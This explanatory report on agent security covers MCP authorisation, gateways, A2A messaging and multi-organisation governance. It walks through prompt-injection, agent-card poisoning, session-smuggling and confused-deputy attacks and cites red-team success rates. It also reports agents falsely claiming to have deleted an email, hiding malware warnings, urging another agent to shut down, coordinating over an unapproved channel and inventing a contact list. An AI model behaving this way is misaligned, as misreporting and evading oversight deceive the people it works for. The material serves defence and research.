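A shop that writes its own refund tool controls every check between the customer's message and the payment. If the shop uses someone else's tool through MCP, the tool's owner controls some of those checks, and the service that issues access tokens controls others. The shop can still decide which MCP servers the agent may use, what the agent may send them and how the agent uses their responses.

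### The path of one tool call

Suppose an employee asks an agent to share the March sales report with a colleague. The agent uses an MCP server run by the company's file-storage provider. Someone can check the request at eight points, but the company doesn't control all of them.

| Point | What to check | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted servers | Has the company approved this server? | The company |
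| Pinned tool definition | Does the tool's description match the approved one? | The company, through the host or a gateway |
| Agent's identity | Which program is making the request? | The authorisation server, which issues access tokens |
| User's permission | What has the employee allowed the agent to do? | The employee and the authorisation server |
| Arguments | May the agent send this file to this person? | The company, through the harness or a gateway |
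| Server's own check | May this employee share this file? | The storage provider |
| Returned content | Does the answer contain planted instructions? | The company |
| Log | Who did what, and for whom? | The company and the provider each keep their own |

The list of permitted servers should include each server's publisher and exact version, because the postmark-mcp server imitated a trusted company and became malicious in an update. The NSA recommends using servers that are still maintained, since many popular ones have been abandoned, and suggests offering approved servers to staff through an internal registry.

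The July 2026 version of MCP makes it easier to pin a tool definition, which means blocking the tool if its fingerprint changes. Before then, a server could show different tools to each connection or add tools after the agent had called another one. Under *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, the list of tools may now vary only with the caller's permissions or over time, such as after an update. A malicious server could still show a harmless description to the security team's account and a different one to an employee's, so the host should check the text against the pinned definition each time an employee's agent loads it.

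Requests normally include the name of the agent's software, but the software supplies this name itself. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the network-security firm Akamai warn in *The New MCP Specification* that an attacker can put anything in these unsigned details, even a claim to be an administrator. The server should take the identity from the access token instead.

The employee's permission consists of scopes, such as permission to read files or to change them. If the agent lacks a scope, the server can refuse the call and name the missing one, and the agent's software can request it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the official specification, recommends requesting the new scope together with all the earlier ones, so the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent's permissions can therefore grow during a long task, so an attacker who tricks it late can do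 more damage. Starting each task with a new token that has few scopes would limit this.

A schema check on the arguments can confirm that the recipient field contains an email address, but not that the address belongs to the right colleague. The company can add its own rule, such as allowing the agent to share files only with company addresses.

The NSA recommends logging the exact arguments, the identities involved and, where feasible, a fingerprint of each result. Many MCP implementations record far less or nothing. Exact arguments often contain private data, so the log needs protection. The July version also standardises where to put a tracking number in each request, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. This helps the company match its records with the provider's.

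### How MCP's authorisation rules changed

MCP's access rules use OAuth, which lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. The user logs in through an authorisation server, which gives the program an access token. The program sends this token to the MCP server with every request.

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, had no authorisation framework, so developers of remote servers had to design their own checks or do without. The March 2025 version added one based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It also let servers label tools as read-only or destructive. These labels help honest developers, but a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only.

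In June 2025, the project separated the MCP server from the authorisation server. Parecki (2025) explains that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in, which made it easier to use a company's existing login system. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) also required clients to specify which server each token was for, so that malicious servers could not obtain tokens for other services.

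The November 2025 version dealt with agents that ask for too much access at the start. It let a server prompt the client to ask the user for an extra permission when a task needed it. Auth0, which sells login software, describes this as support for least privilege. The same version recommended a new method in which client programs identify themselves with a web address where the authorisation server can look up their details. This method is less reliable for programs on a user's own computer, because another program there can impersonate them.

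The 28 July 2026 version of MCP added a check on which authorisation server sent a login response. It also banned clients from reusing credentials from one authorisation server with another. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that both are established OAuth practices, which the new version applies more explicitly to agents.

Authorisation is still optional in the July version. The rules also don't apply to local servers, which take their credentials from the computer they run on.

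### Tokens that work for only one server

An audience-bound token names the server it is for, and every other server must reject it. This protects users from a kind of phishing. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* gives the example of someone who searches the web for an MCP server to manage travel plans and finds a malicious one that looks legitimate. Without audience binding, that server could send the user to the real login page of another service, such as their email provider. After the user logged in, the client would give the resulting token to the malicious server, which could then read the user's email.

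With audience binding, the client's request to the authorisation server specifies that the token is for the travel server's address. The authorisation server can refuse the request or issue a token that the email service won't accept.

Audience binding works only if the authorisation server supports it and the email service checks the token. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says many MCP servers still omit the check, even though the specification has required it since June 2025. Audience binding also doesn't protect someone who has chosen to trust a malicious server. Users of postmark-mcp wanted it to send their email, so a token made only for that server would still have let it copy every message.

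### Is issuer validation mandatory?

An agent that uses several services may rely on several authorisation servers, and an attacker may control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the client starts a login with the attacker's server, but the attacker redirects the user to a legitimate one. The legitimate server returns a one-time code that the client can exchange for a token. The client still associates the login with the attacker's server, so it sends the code there.

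Issuer validation prevents this by having the authorisation server include its name in the response. The client compares that name with the one it recorded at the start and stops if they differ.

Accounts of the July version call this check both recommended and required because clients and authorisation servers have different rules. Clients must compare the name whenever a response includes one, and must reject a response without a name if the authorisation server had indicated it would include one. But authorisation servers are only advised to send the name. If a server neither indicates that it will send the name nor sends it, the client goes ahead without the check.

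In a mix-up attack, the client has the attacker's details on file, and the attacker will not promise to send a name. The check therefore works only if the honest server sends one anyway. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says the change "closes" the problem, but that is too strong because servers don't have to send the name. The specification says a future version should require them to.

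### What the stateless design removed

Before July 2026, a client and server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and the features each supported. The server could also issue a session ID, which the client sent with later requests so the server could link them. The July version removed the handshake and the session ID. Each request now carries the information the server needs to process it, so a company can run many copies of a server and let any of them respond.

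Alexander argues that sessions had never worked reliably, because host applications kept them open for different lengths of time. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open until the user closed the program. A server that stored a shopping basket in the session could therefore lose the basket between two calls or share it between unrelated conversations.

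Under the new design, the server creates the basket and returns a handle that identifies it. The model includes the handle in later calls to add items or pay. Several agents can share one basket by using the same handle, while each agent has its own browser window.

The new design also removed two ways to attack an agent. An attacker can no longer steal an MCP session ID and impersonate the user, although the old protocol didn't require servers to issue one. A server can now ask the user a question only while processing a request from the client, so a malicious server can't interrupt at other times.

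### Who has to protect the handles?

Server developers are now responsible for making sure that each handle belongs to the person using it. Alexander recommends checking the handle against the caller's identity on every call, but MCP doesn't require it. If a server has no authentication, anyone who knows the handle can use it. For such servers, he advises developers to use handles that have at least 128 bits of randomness and that expire.

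Critics think many developers will get this wrong. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that instructions planted in a support ticket could make an agent reveal a handle to an attacker. The agent can reveal it because a handle appears in the conversation, whereas a session ID travelled in a part of the request that the model didn't need to see.

Kale's headline applies only to servers that accept a handle without checking who sent it. If the server makes that check, a stranger who steals a handle can't use it. Many widely used servers already work this way. GitHub's MCP server, for example, identifies a code change by a number that anyone can guess, and relies on the user's permissions to protect the change. However, an identity check doesn't help if an attacker tricks the agent into using its own user's handle, because the request still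 comes from that user.

Developers have a similar problem with paused tasks. If a tool needs human approval, the server may give the client a record of the unfinished task, which the client returns with the person's answer. A dishonest client could change the record, for example by increasing a refund after someone has approved it. Zavodchik and colleagues note that the specification tells developers to verify the record but doesn't explain how.

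The July version also formalised long-running tasks and MCP Apps, which are interactive panels that a server displays inside the host. An attacker can start many tasks that need a lot of computing power and then disconnect, so operators need to limit how much work each user can request. An attacker may also store malicious code that runs when someone opens a panel. The host has to isolate the panel from the rest of the application, but an isolated panel can still show a fake login form.

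Supporters of the new design emphasize how it helps the companies that run agents. McLuckie (2026), in *7-28 Hands MCP to Platform Teams*, says that companies previously struggled to decide whether to allow a call because part of the information was in the session. Each request now contains its own context, so a company can apply one policy to every call. McLuckie runs a company that has adopted the new version, while Akamai sells protection against the risks its researchers describe. The two claims are compatible, because the new design can make central control easier while leaving a badly written server more exposed.

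### What the NSA recommends

The NSA published its guidance in May 2026, two months before the new version. Its main criticism is that people adopted MCP faster than its security developed, and that the protocol leaves most protections to whoever builds the software. It quotes MCP's documentation, which says the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles". The guidance also criticises MCP for having no standard way to exchange role-based permissions, such as letting one user read records and another delete them.

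The July version addresses part of this criticism by removing sessions and restricting prompts from servers. But it only recommends short-lived tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the full list of changes, includes no requirement for a new approval when a server changes a tool's description.

The NSA's advice mostly adapts ordinary security practice:

- Separate tools that handle public information, such as weather data, from those that handle health or financial records.
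- Run each tool in a sandbox, and use a filter to control which outside addresses it can contact.
- Check every argument against the expected format and range, and treat every tool's output as untrusted before passing it to the next tool.
- Sign important messages and give them an expiry time, so nobody can alter them or send them again later.

The first two measures work even if an attacker has fooled the model. Signing is harder to adopt because MCP doesn't include it and both sides have to add it themselves. The NSA draws on general web-security standards from OWASP, a non-profit organisation, but doesn't cite OWASP's MCP Top 10, a list of risks specific to MCP.

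### How many servers have no authentication?

The available counts are rough. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey in which about 41% of remote servers had no authentication, implying nearly 3,300 such servers. Kale reports that the firm Censys scanned the public internet in late April 2026 and found 12,520 MCP services.

The Censys figure covers services that anyone could reach, but some of them may refuse to run a tool without a token. Applying the 41% to the Censys total would also be wrong, because the two studies may have covered different kinds of server. Neither figure includes local servers or those inside a company's network.

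An MCP server that only provides weather forecasts may not need a login check, but the NSA warns that someone may later use such a server for sensitive data, such as information about the people or property at a location. It recommends that companies regularly scan their networks for MCP servers that nobody has approved or that don't require a login.

### Checks at each server or at a central gateway

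A gateway is a program that sits between a company's agents and the MCP servers they use. The company can use it to block unapproved servers, compare tool descriptions with the pinned versions and keep one log of every call. Without a gateway, the company has to set up these checks in every host application, and staff may connect new servers without telling anyone. McLuckie says most companies he talks to first encountered MCP this way, when developers connected a dozen servers before anyone responsible for the company's systems could ask questions.

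The July version makes gateways easier to build, because each request to a remote server now has to name the tool in a header, a short label outside the main message. A gateway can allow or block a tool without reading the rest of the request. But Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the message. A gateway that reads only the header would let the request through, so the server or the gateway has to check that the two match. Developers can also copy a tool's arguments into headers, so passwords or personal data may end up in the logs of every system along the route.

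A gateway can't replace the server's own checks. The storage provider has records of who owns the March sales report and who may share it, while the gateway usually receives only a file name and an address. The gateway may also have no information about which person an agent is working for. Oasis Security's *Stateless MCP is Simpler, Identity is More Complex Than Ever* argues that gateways protect the connection to a tool but not the identity behind the request, though the firm sells a product that covers both.

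A network gateway also can't detect calls to a local server, because they never leave the employee's computer. It might detect the server contacting an outside address, but not reading or deleting local files. A company has to control local servers on the computer itself, for example by allowing only approved programs and running them in a sandbox. A gateway also can't monitor what a remote server does after receiving a call. If postmark-mcp had run as a remote service, a gateway would have recorded an ordinary request to send an email, but not the extra copy that the server sent to its developer.

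The hardest requests to judge are harmful ones that the user has permission to make. If planted text causes the agent to share the sales report with the wrong colleague, the tool, the token and the arguments are all valid. A rule can block addresses outside the company, but it can't identify which colleague the employee meant. A gateway could use another model to compare the call with the employee's original request, but that model can make mistakes. The NSA says that security proxies designed for MCP are at an early stage and advises caution when using them with sensitive data.

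A gateway can also increase the damage from a single break-in. If it stores access tokens for every service, an attacker who takes it over can use them all, much as the thieves who stole Drift's tokens reached hundreds of companies' data. McLuckie recommends exchanging each employee's token for one with fewer permissions before the agent uses it. If these replacement tokens also expire quickly and the gateway doesn't store the originals, an attacker can do less with the tokens they steal. But someone who controls the gateway can still misuse every request that passes through it, so each server needs to enforce its own limits.

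## What changes when agents send messages to other agents?

A gateway can check a tool call against a rule because the call names one function and lists its inputs. A message to another agent is often a request in ordinary language, such as "sort out this month's invoices", and the agent that receives it decides what to do. The sender can't list the resulting actions in advance, and the receiver often can't tell who made the original request.

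### How A2A works

Google's A2A protocol gives agents from different makers a common way to pass work to each other. Tyk's *A2A protocol* notes that the Linux Foundation has hosted the project since June 2025 and that the protocol reached version 1.0 in 2026. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* describes the agents as "potentially opaque", which means they cooperate without access to each other's memory or tools.

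Suppose an employee asks an office assistant which invoices are overdue, and the assistant passes the question to the company's finance agent:

1. The assistant fetches the finance agent's card, a short file that gives its name, abilities, web address and login method.
2. The assistant logs in. As Mastra's *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?* explains, some agents then supply a fuller card with abilities they don't show to strangers.
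3. The assistant sends a message, which can contain text, a file, a link or structured data.
4. The finance agent opens a task with its own ID, history and current state.
5. If the finance agent needs to know which month the employee means, it changes the task's state to show that it needs input, and the assistant replies with another message.
6. The finance agent returns an artifact, the protocol's name for a finished result. Here the artifact is a list of invoices.

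The Agentic AI Foundation reduces the protocol to four objects (card, task, message and artifact) and treats the rest of the specification as details of how to transport them.

A2A doesn't search for new agents. According to Mastra, an agent can connect only to one whose domain or name it already has. The operator can therefore use a list of permitted domains to stop an agent from contacting unknown agents.

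### How asking an agent differs from calling a tool

A tool runs fixed code, so a function that lists invoices will not pay them. An agent has to interpret the request, and "sort out this month's invoices" could mean listing them or paying them. The agent may ask questions, so information flows out of the sender's system throughout the task, not only at the start. It keeps a history, so an earlier message can change the meaning of a later one, and a filter that checks one message at a time may miss this. It may also pass part of the work to a third agent unknown to the sender, possibly at another company.

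These differences weaken several of the checks that work for tools. Pinning an agent's card doesn't detect changes to its model, instructions or tools, and a schema check reveals little about a request in ordinary language. A message log records what the agents wrote to each other, which may differ from what they did.

### Misleading cards

An agent card creates the same weakness as an MCP tool description. The delegating agent's model reads the cards to decide which agent should get each task. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes an attack in which a card also contains instructions that may lead the model to send the user's data to the attacker. *One Agent to Rule Them All* traces the problem to developers who put the text of an outside agent's card into the delegating agent's own instructions. As with a poisoned tool, the attack can work even if the malicious agent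 never receives a task.

A card can also mislead without hidden instructions. If an agent falsely advertises itself as the best choice for every financial question, the model may send it confidential work, and a scanner would find nothing suspicious in the card's wording. The operator can prevent this by choosing the agent in ordinary code, for example by sending every invoice question to one named agent, but then the assistant can no longer pick a better specialist by itself.

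### Attacks that build up over a conversation

A malicious agent can adapt its messages to its victim's replies, while the text of a poisoned document is fixed. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, described a technique it calls agent session smuggling. A rogue agent builds trust over several messages and slips harmful instructions into an otherwise normal conversation.

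For example, an assistant might ask an outside research agent for market news. The research agent answers several questions well, then asks which shares the user owns so it can choose more relevant stories. A few messages later, it asks the assistant to place an order. Each request follows naturally from the last, and the user may see only the final summary.

Unit 42 says that any protocol that keeps track of earlier messages allows this, so it is not a flaw in A2A itself. A new version of the protocol is therefore unlikely to fix it. The operator can limit the number of messages per task, restrict what the assistant may disclose, and require the user to confirm an order on a screen that neither agent controls.

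Unit 42 also attacked a multi-agent system on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, where a supervisor agent passes requests to specialists. The researchers worked out how the system routed requests and which specialists it had, then wrote requests that would reach the specialist they chose. They extracted agents' instructions and made agents call tools with malicious inputs. Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks, together with a step that screens requests first, blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated. The filter is therefore worth turning on, though attackers may adapt to it.

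### How planted text spreads

Planted text can gain authority as it passes from one agent to the next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this on three popular frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In most of these systems, an orchestrator agent assigns work to other agents that browse the web, read files or run code. These agents report problems to the orchestrator, which adjusts its plan.

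In one attack, a user asks the system to open a web page, and the page shows a fake error message claiming that a file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The browsing agent reports the error to the orchestrator. The orchestrator trusts the report because it comes from another agent in the system, and tells a different agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer. The browsing agent is a confused deputy because it passes on the attacker's request as its own finding.

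The researchers ran each version of the attack ten times with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, except that CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models. They report average success rates of 45% to 64%, depending on the set-up, compared with 0% to 1% for three standard prompt injections. For the three AutoGen set-ups, the paper seems to have swapped the web-page average with the local-file average. Going by its figures for individual models, the web attack succeeded 67% to 77% of the time in those set-ups.

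Safety training in the individual models gave little protection. GPT-4o never ran the kind of harmful program the attacker wanted when a user asked for it directly, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web attacks. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program, but the file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning people not to run it, and a third agent ran it.

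Some planted instructions also tell each agent to pass them on to other agents. Triedman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such instructions led systems built on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed both spreading and resistance in a less controlled setting. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, the software that the Cline attacker installed on developers' machines. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and a shell, and they talked to people and to each other on the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The paper describes individual cases, so it shows that certain failures can happen but not how often.

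In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat group. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. When he reminded Ash of one, Ash emailed another agent to try to get it to shut down. Ash also sent the link to a third agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too.

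In another case, a researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update containing encoded instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the text, identified it as an attempt to steal data and refused. It also rejected the same instructions when they were in an image. The constitution may have worked because it looked like a friendly project, while the fake update resembled a known attack, but two cases are too few to confirm this.

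### Do models obey other agents more readily than people?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, gave 18 models access to a terminal and tried to make them install malware. The command came directly from a user, from hidden text in a document, or from another agent that had read such a document. The researchers combined three versions of the command with two manipulative messages and tried each of the six resulting prompts up to three times. They counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded.

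| Source of the command | Vulnerable models | Share of model-and-prompt pairs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 74% |
| Document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 81% |

The 100% figure means that every model failed at least once, not that every attack worked. The last column, which comes from adding up the paper's detailed results, shows the difference better. Some models behaved very differently depending on where the prompt came from. Claude Opus 4 ran the malware for two of the six prompts from a user, one from a document and five from another agent. Llama 4 never ran it for a user or a document but ran it for four of the six prompts from another agent.

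Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than people, but their experiment doesn't quite show this because the wording changed along with the source. Users and documents delivered the command inside a manipulative message in capital letters or odd spelling, which may have made the models suspicious. The first agent passed on only the bare command. The second agent's instructions also said that other agents would call on it to do jobs. To tell whether the source or the wording made the difference, the researchers would have had to send the same bare command from a user.

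A smaller test supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool meant only for testing network connections, and tried it with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The manipulative messages from users and documents still got all three models to insert a command into the tool's input. The request from another agent failed on all three, because the models used only the network address from it. If models simply trusted other agents more, that request should have been the most successful.

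Whichever explanation is right, splitting a job between agents can remove the clues that would have made a model refuse. The narrow tool helped only because the tested agents ignored the extra text. When the researchers used a file-search program with an option to run other commands, the attack from another agent again worked on all three models. The tool's own code therefore has to reject such options.

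All 18 models date from July 2025 or earlier, and those Triedman and colleagues tested are older. In later tests of poisoned tool descriptions, some newer models were much harder to trick than earlier ones and others were easier, so the 2025 rates are a poor estimate for any current model. The cases in *Agents of Chaos* show that some of the same weaknesses remained in early 2026, but do not repeat the earlier measurements.

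### Mistakes that agents reinforce

Agents can also mislead each other without an attacker's instructions. Shapira and colleagues found that agents often reported success when they had failed. Ash, for example, said it had deleted a secret email but had only reset its own access to the mailbox. Ash's owner could still see the message on the provider's website. Another agent receiving this report would have no reason to check. Agents can also fail to pass on warnings. In several of Triedman and colleagues' tests, the coding agent marked a program as malicious in its comments but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the program.

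A second agent is a weak check if it relies on the same evidence as the first. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents correctly refused to believe him and congratulated each other on Discord. But they had checked the story by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes.

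Messages between agents can also improve safety. When a researcher asked two agents for the same file operation, one complied and the other refused. The agent that refused warned the other that the requests looked like a gradual attempt to explore their systems, and they agreed to be more careful. Both had received the requests directly, so each had evidence besides the other's messages.

Agents may also continue a pointless exchange until someone stops them. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they carried on for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, so the cost was small. But they also started a new project together, and one set up a recurring job to check for messages indefinitely. An operator can prevent this by using ordinary code to limit messages, time and spending.

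### Whose permissions should apply?

In the invoice example, the employee may read invoices but not pay them. The finance agent can do both because it also works for the accounts team. Suppose the assistant may read invoices and request payments of up to £2,000 on behalf of people who are allowed to make them.

| | Read invoices | Pay invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes | No |
| Assistant | Yes | Request up to £2,000 |
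| Finance agent | Yes | Up to £10,000 |
| Overlap | Yes | No |

The safe rule is to allow only what everyone in the chain may do. If P₀ is the set of actions the user may take or request, and P₁ to Pₙ are the corresponding sets for the agents, the permitted actions are

P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

where ∩ means the actions that the sets have in common. Adding an agent to the chain can shrink this set but never enlarge it. For spending limits, the lowest one applies, so a manager with a £500 limit could use the same agents to pay up to £500.

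If the finance agent uses its own permissions instead, the employee can make payments of up to £10,000 just by asking. The employee could trigger a payment by accident if the finance agent takes "sort out the invoices" to mean "pay them". An attacker could also use the finance agent's permissions without contacting it, by hiding an instruction in a PDF invoice. The assistant reads the instruction and asks the finance agent for a payment, and the bank receives a valid request from an authorised agent.

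To apply the overlap, the payment system needs reliable information about who made the request. The assistant's claim that it acts for a manager is not enough, since an attacker could have supplied it. Pillar Security's *Agent Session Smuggling and A2A Identity Impersonation* recommends using a token with limited permissions at every handoff and rejecting identity claims that don't match. The token should identify both the employee and the assistant, and the payment system's own code should determine what they may do.

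As with a single tool call, the overlap can't stop a planted request that the user has permission to make, such as a payment when a manager has asked only for a summary. The token should therefore also be limited to the current task, which here is reading. The rule can block legitimate work, for example when the employee finds an urgent bill. The finance agent could then prepare the payment and leave it for someone in accounts to approve under their own authority. Scheduled jobs run with no user present, so the company has to decide whose permissions they use.

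### What a signature proves

Version 1.0 of A2A includes a way to verify signed agent cards, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. The card's publisher converts the text to a standard form and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the card and that nobody has changed it since. This stops an attacker from passing off a copy of a company's card with the web address changed to their own, provided the software reading the card has the right public key and rejects cards that fail the check.

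A signature doesn't show that the card is true or safe to read. A malicious developer can sign a card full of false claims and planted instructions. The signature also stays valid if an attacker takes over the agent after the company signs the card.

Signed messages have the same strengths and limits. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed his Discord name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed in the channel they had been using, because the account's ID number was different. When the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the name and deleted its own memory and settings files at his request. Requiring the owner's signature would have exposed the impostor in both channels. But it would not have helped against the false constitution, because the email urging another agent to shut down really came from Ash.

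A signature proves only who sent the latest message. The finance agent can confirm that the assistant requested a payment, but not whether the request originated with the employee or with a supplier's PDF. The assistant could attach the employee's original signed request so that the payment system can compare it with the payment. This works well if the employee filled in a form with a supplier and an amount. If the employee wrote "sort out this month's invoices", somebody still has to decide whether that included paying them.

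## Who is in control when agents from different organisations interact?

When one company runs both the office assistant and the finance agent, it can limit what each may do and read both logs if a payment goes wrong. If the assistant belongs to a customer and the finance agent to a supplier, each company can do this only for its own agent. To limit the other agent or read its log, it depends on the other company or on rules they both accept.

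Reid and colleagues at the research organisation Gradient Institute examined this problem for the Australian government in August 2026. Their report was the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*. They sort deployments into three tiers by the rules that all the interacting agents share, and argue that the weaker those rules are, the fewer of the necessary controls a company can apply by itself.

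### Three tiers of governance

| Tier | Example | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | A company's chatbot passes travel requests to its booking agent | The company |
| Federated governance: several organisations accept shared rules | Sellers' agents set prices in an online marketplace | Each company for its own agents, and the marketplace or the companies jointly for what happens between them |
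| Open environments: no common authority | An agent deals with strangers' agents on the internet | Each company for its own agent, while everything else depends on voluntary standards |

Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer's agent that orders coffee with the entries "quantity: 18" and "delivery date: 03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. If both agents belonged to one company, that company could define what the entries mean. Two companies have to agree on a definition, or a marketplace has to impose one. In an open environment, nobody can make a stranger's agent use a shared definition.

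A company that sends an agent into an open environment can restrict it so tightly that a hostile partner can do little harm. It can also give the agent more freedom and join other companies in voluntary standards, such as shared records of each agent's identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues consider these systems immature. One person could register many agents and have them praise each other. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. The number of agents that recommend someone is therefore a poor reason to trust them, although running many agents isn't proof of fraud, since a person may do so openly.

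According to Reid and colleagues, a company enters a tier by choosing where to deploy its agents, but they warn that a customer can change the tier by sending an agent to a service designed for people. Shared rules apply if the customer has logged in and accepted the company's terms. If an anonymous visitor's agent uses the same chat window, the company may not notice that it is dealing with a stranger's agent.

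### Four practices that come under strain

Attribution means working out which agent caused an outcome and who is responsible for that agent. In the coffee example, each company's log contains a correct order, but neither company can see how the other's agent read it. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log in which each company signs the record of its own agent's actions and nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. The companies have to set this up together, or a marketplace can do it for them. As with agent cards, a signature doesn't prove that the signed record is true. Some harms also have no single cause, because they result from many reasonable actions by different agents.

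Authorisation means making sure that an agent acts within the authority its principal gave it. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only when negotiations began, so days later it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer could have prevented this by making the agent check again before closing the deal, but can't cancel it on their own afterwards. A marketplace can add a cooling-off period before deals become final, although sellers would then have to hold stock for orders that might be cancelled.

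Oversight means people can follow what agents are doing and step in. Each company can watch its own agents, but a harmful pattern may be visible only when the activity of all the companies' agents is viewed together. The operator of a shared marketplace can look for such patterns by combining data from every participant. Monitoring can still miss what agents do outside the channels being watched, even within one organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the testing organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated over a channel nobody had approved.

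A company evaluates its agent to establish that it is fit for its purpose, but it can't test the agent together with a partner's agent that it has no access to. The marketplace can provide a test environment and require every participant to use it. Without such an environment, a company can build imitation partners, for example from copies of its own agent. But a copy is likely to interpret an order the same way as the original and so hide the misunderstandings the test should find.

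### How companies used agents in mid-2026

Most companies do not yet face these problems on a large scale. Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect agents to each other on purpose. Many have several agents, but these work separately and interact mainly by accident, when they edit the same document or calendar. The main exception is coding agents that start helper agents to work on parts of a job at the same time.

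Agents that deal with the public mostly have narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering questions from a handbook. An agent may pass a customer to a specialist, but it usually hands over the whole conversation and stops, so there is little back-and-forth that could make a misunderstanding worse.

These findings come from consultations with selected marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for advice on industry practice, so their findings can't show what share of companies use agents in these ways. Regulated firms such as insurers may also be more cautious than most companies.

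In most negotiations involving a company's agent, the other side was still human. The firm Pactum, for example, runs agents that negotiate with human representatives of Walmart's suppliers. Consumers may change this sooner than companies, because they don't need a risk department's approval to start using an agent. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them.

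### Why a second agent may repeat the first one's mistake

Testing each agent separately cannot find failures that arise from the way agents combine. When Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented an earlier report, Tiberio Caetano, one of Reid's co-authors, said that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

Suppose two agents check every invoice, and each misses 10% of the fraudulent ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1%. If they are copies that miss the same invoices, 10% get through and the second check adds nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

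p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the share each agent misses and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, both agents miss 5.5%. In all three cases, each agent catches 90% when tested alone.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. (Reid and colleagues attribute the 60% to more than 350 models, but it comes only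 from the set of 71.) More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

These figures measure how often wrong answers match, not how often two models are wrong together, so they can't replace ρ in the formula. They matter most when a system treats agreement as a sign that an answer is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with a vote among 15 models. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but that answer was often outvoted.

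Correlated mistakes can also affect people who deal with many companies. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if every employer had ranked them randomly. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because a poor candidate should rank low everywhere. But if the models share a prejudice against a certain kind of CV, no employer could tell from its own results that every other employer had rejected the applicant too. A shared agreement could require companies to disclose which models they use, which would at least show how many depend on the same one.

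Different models can also adopt each other's mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

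### Feedback loops

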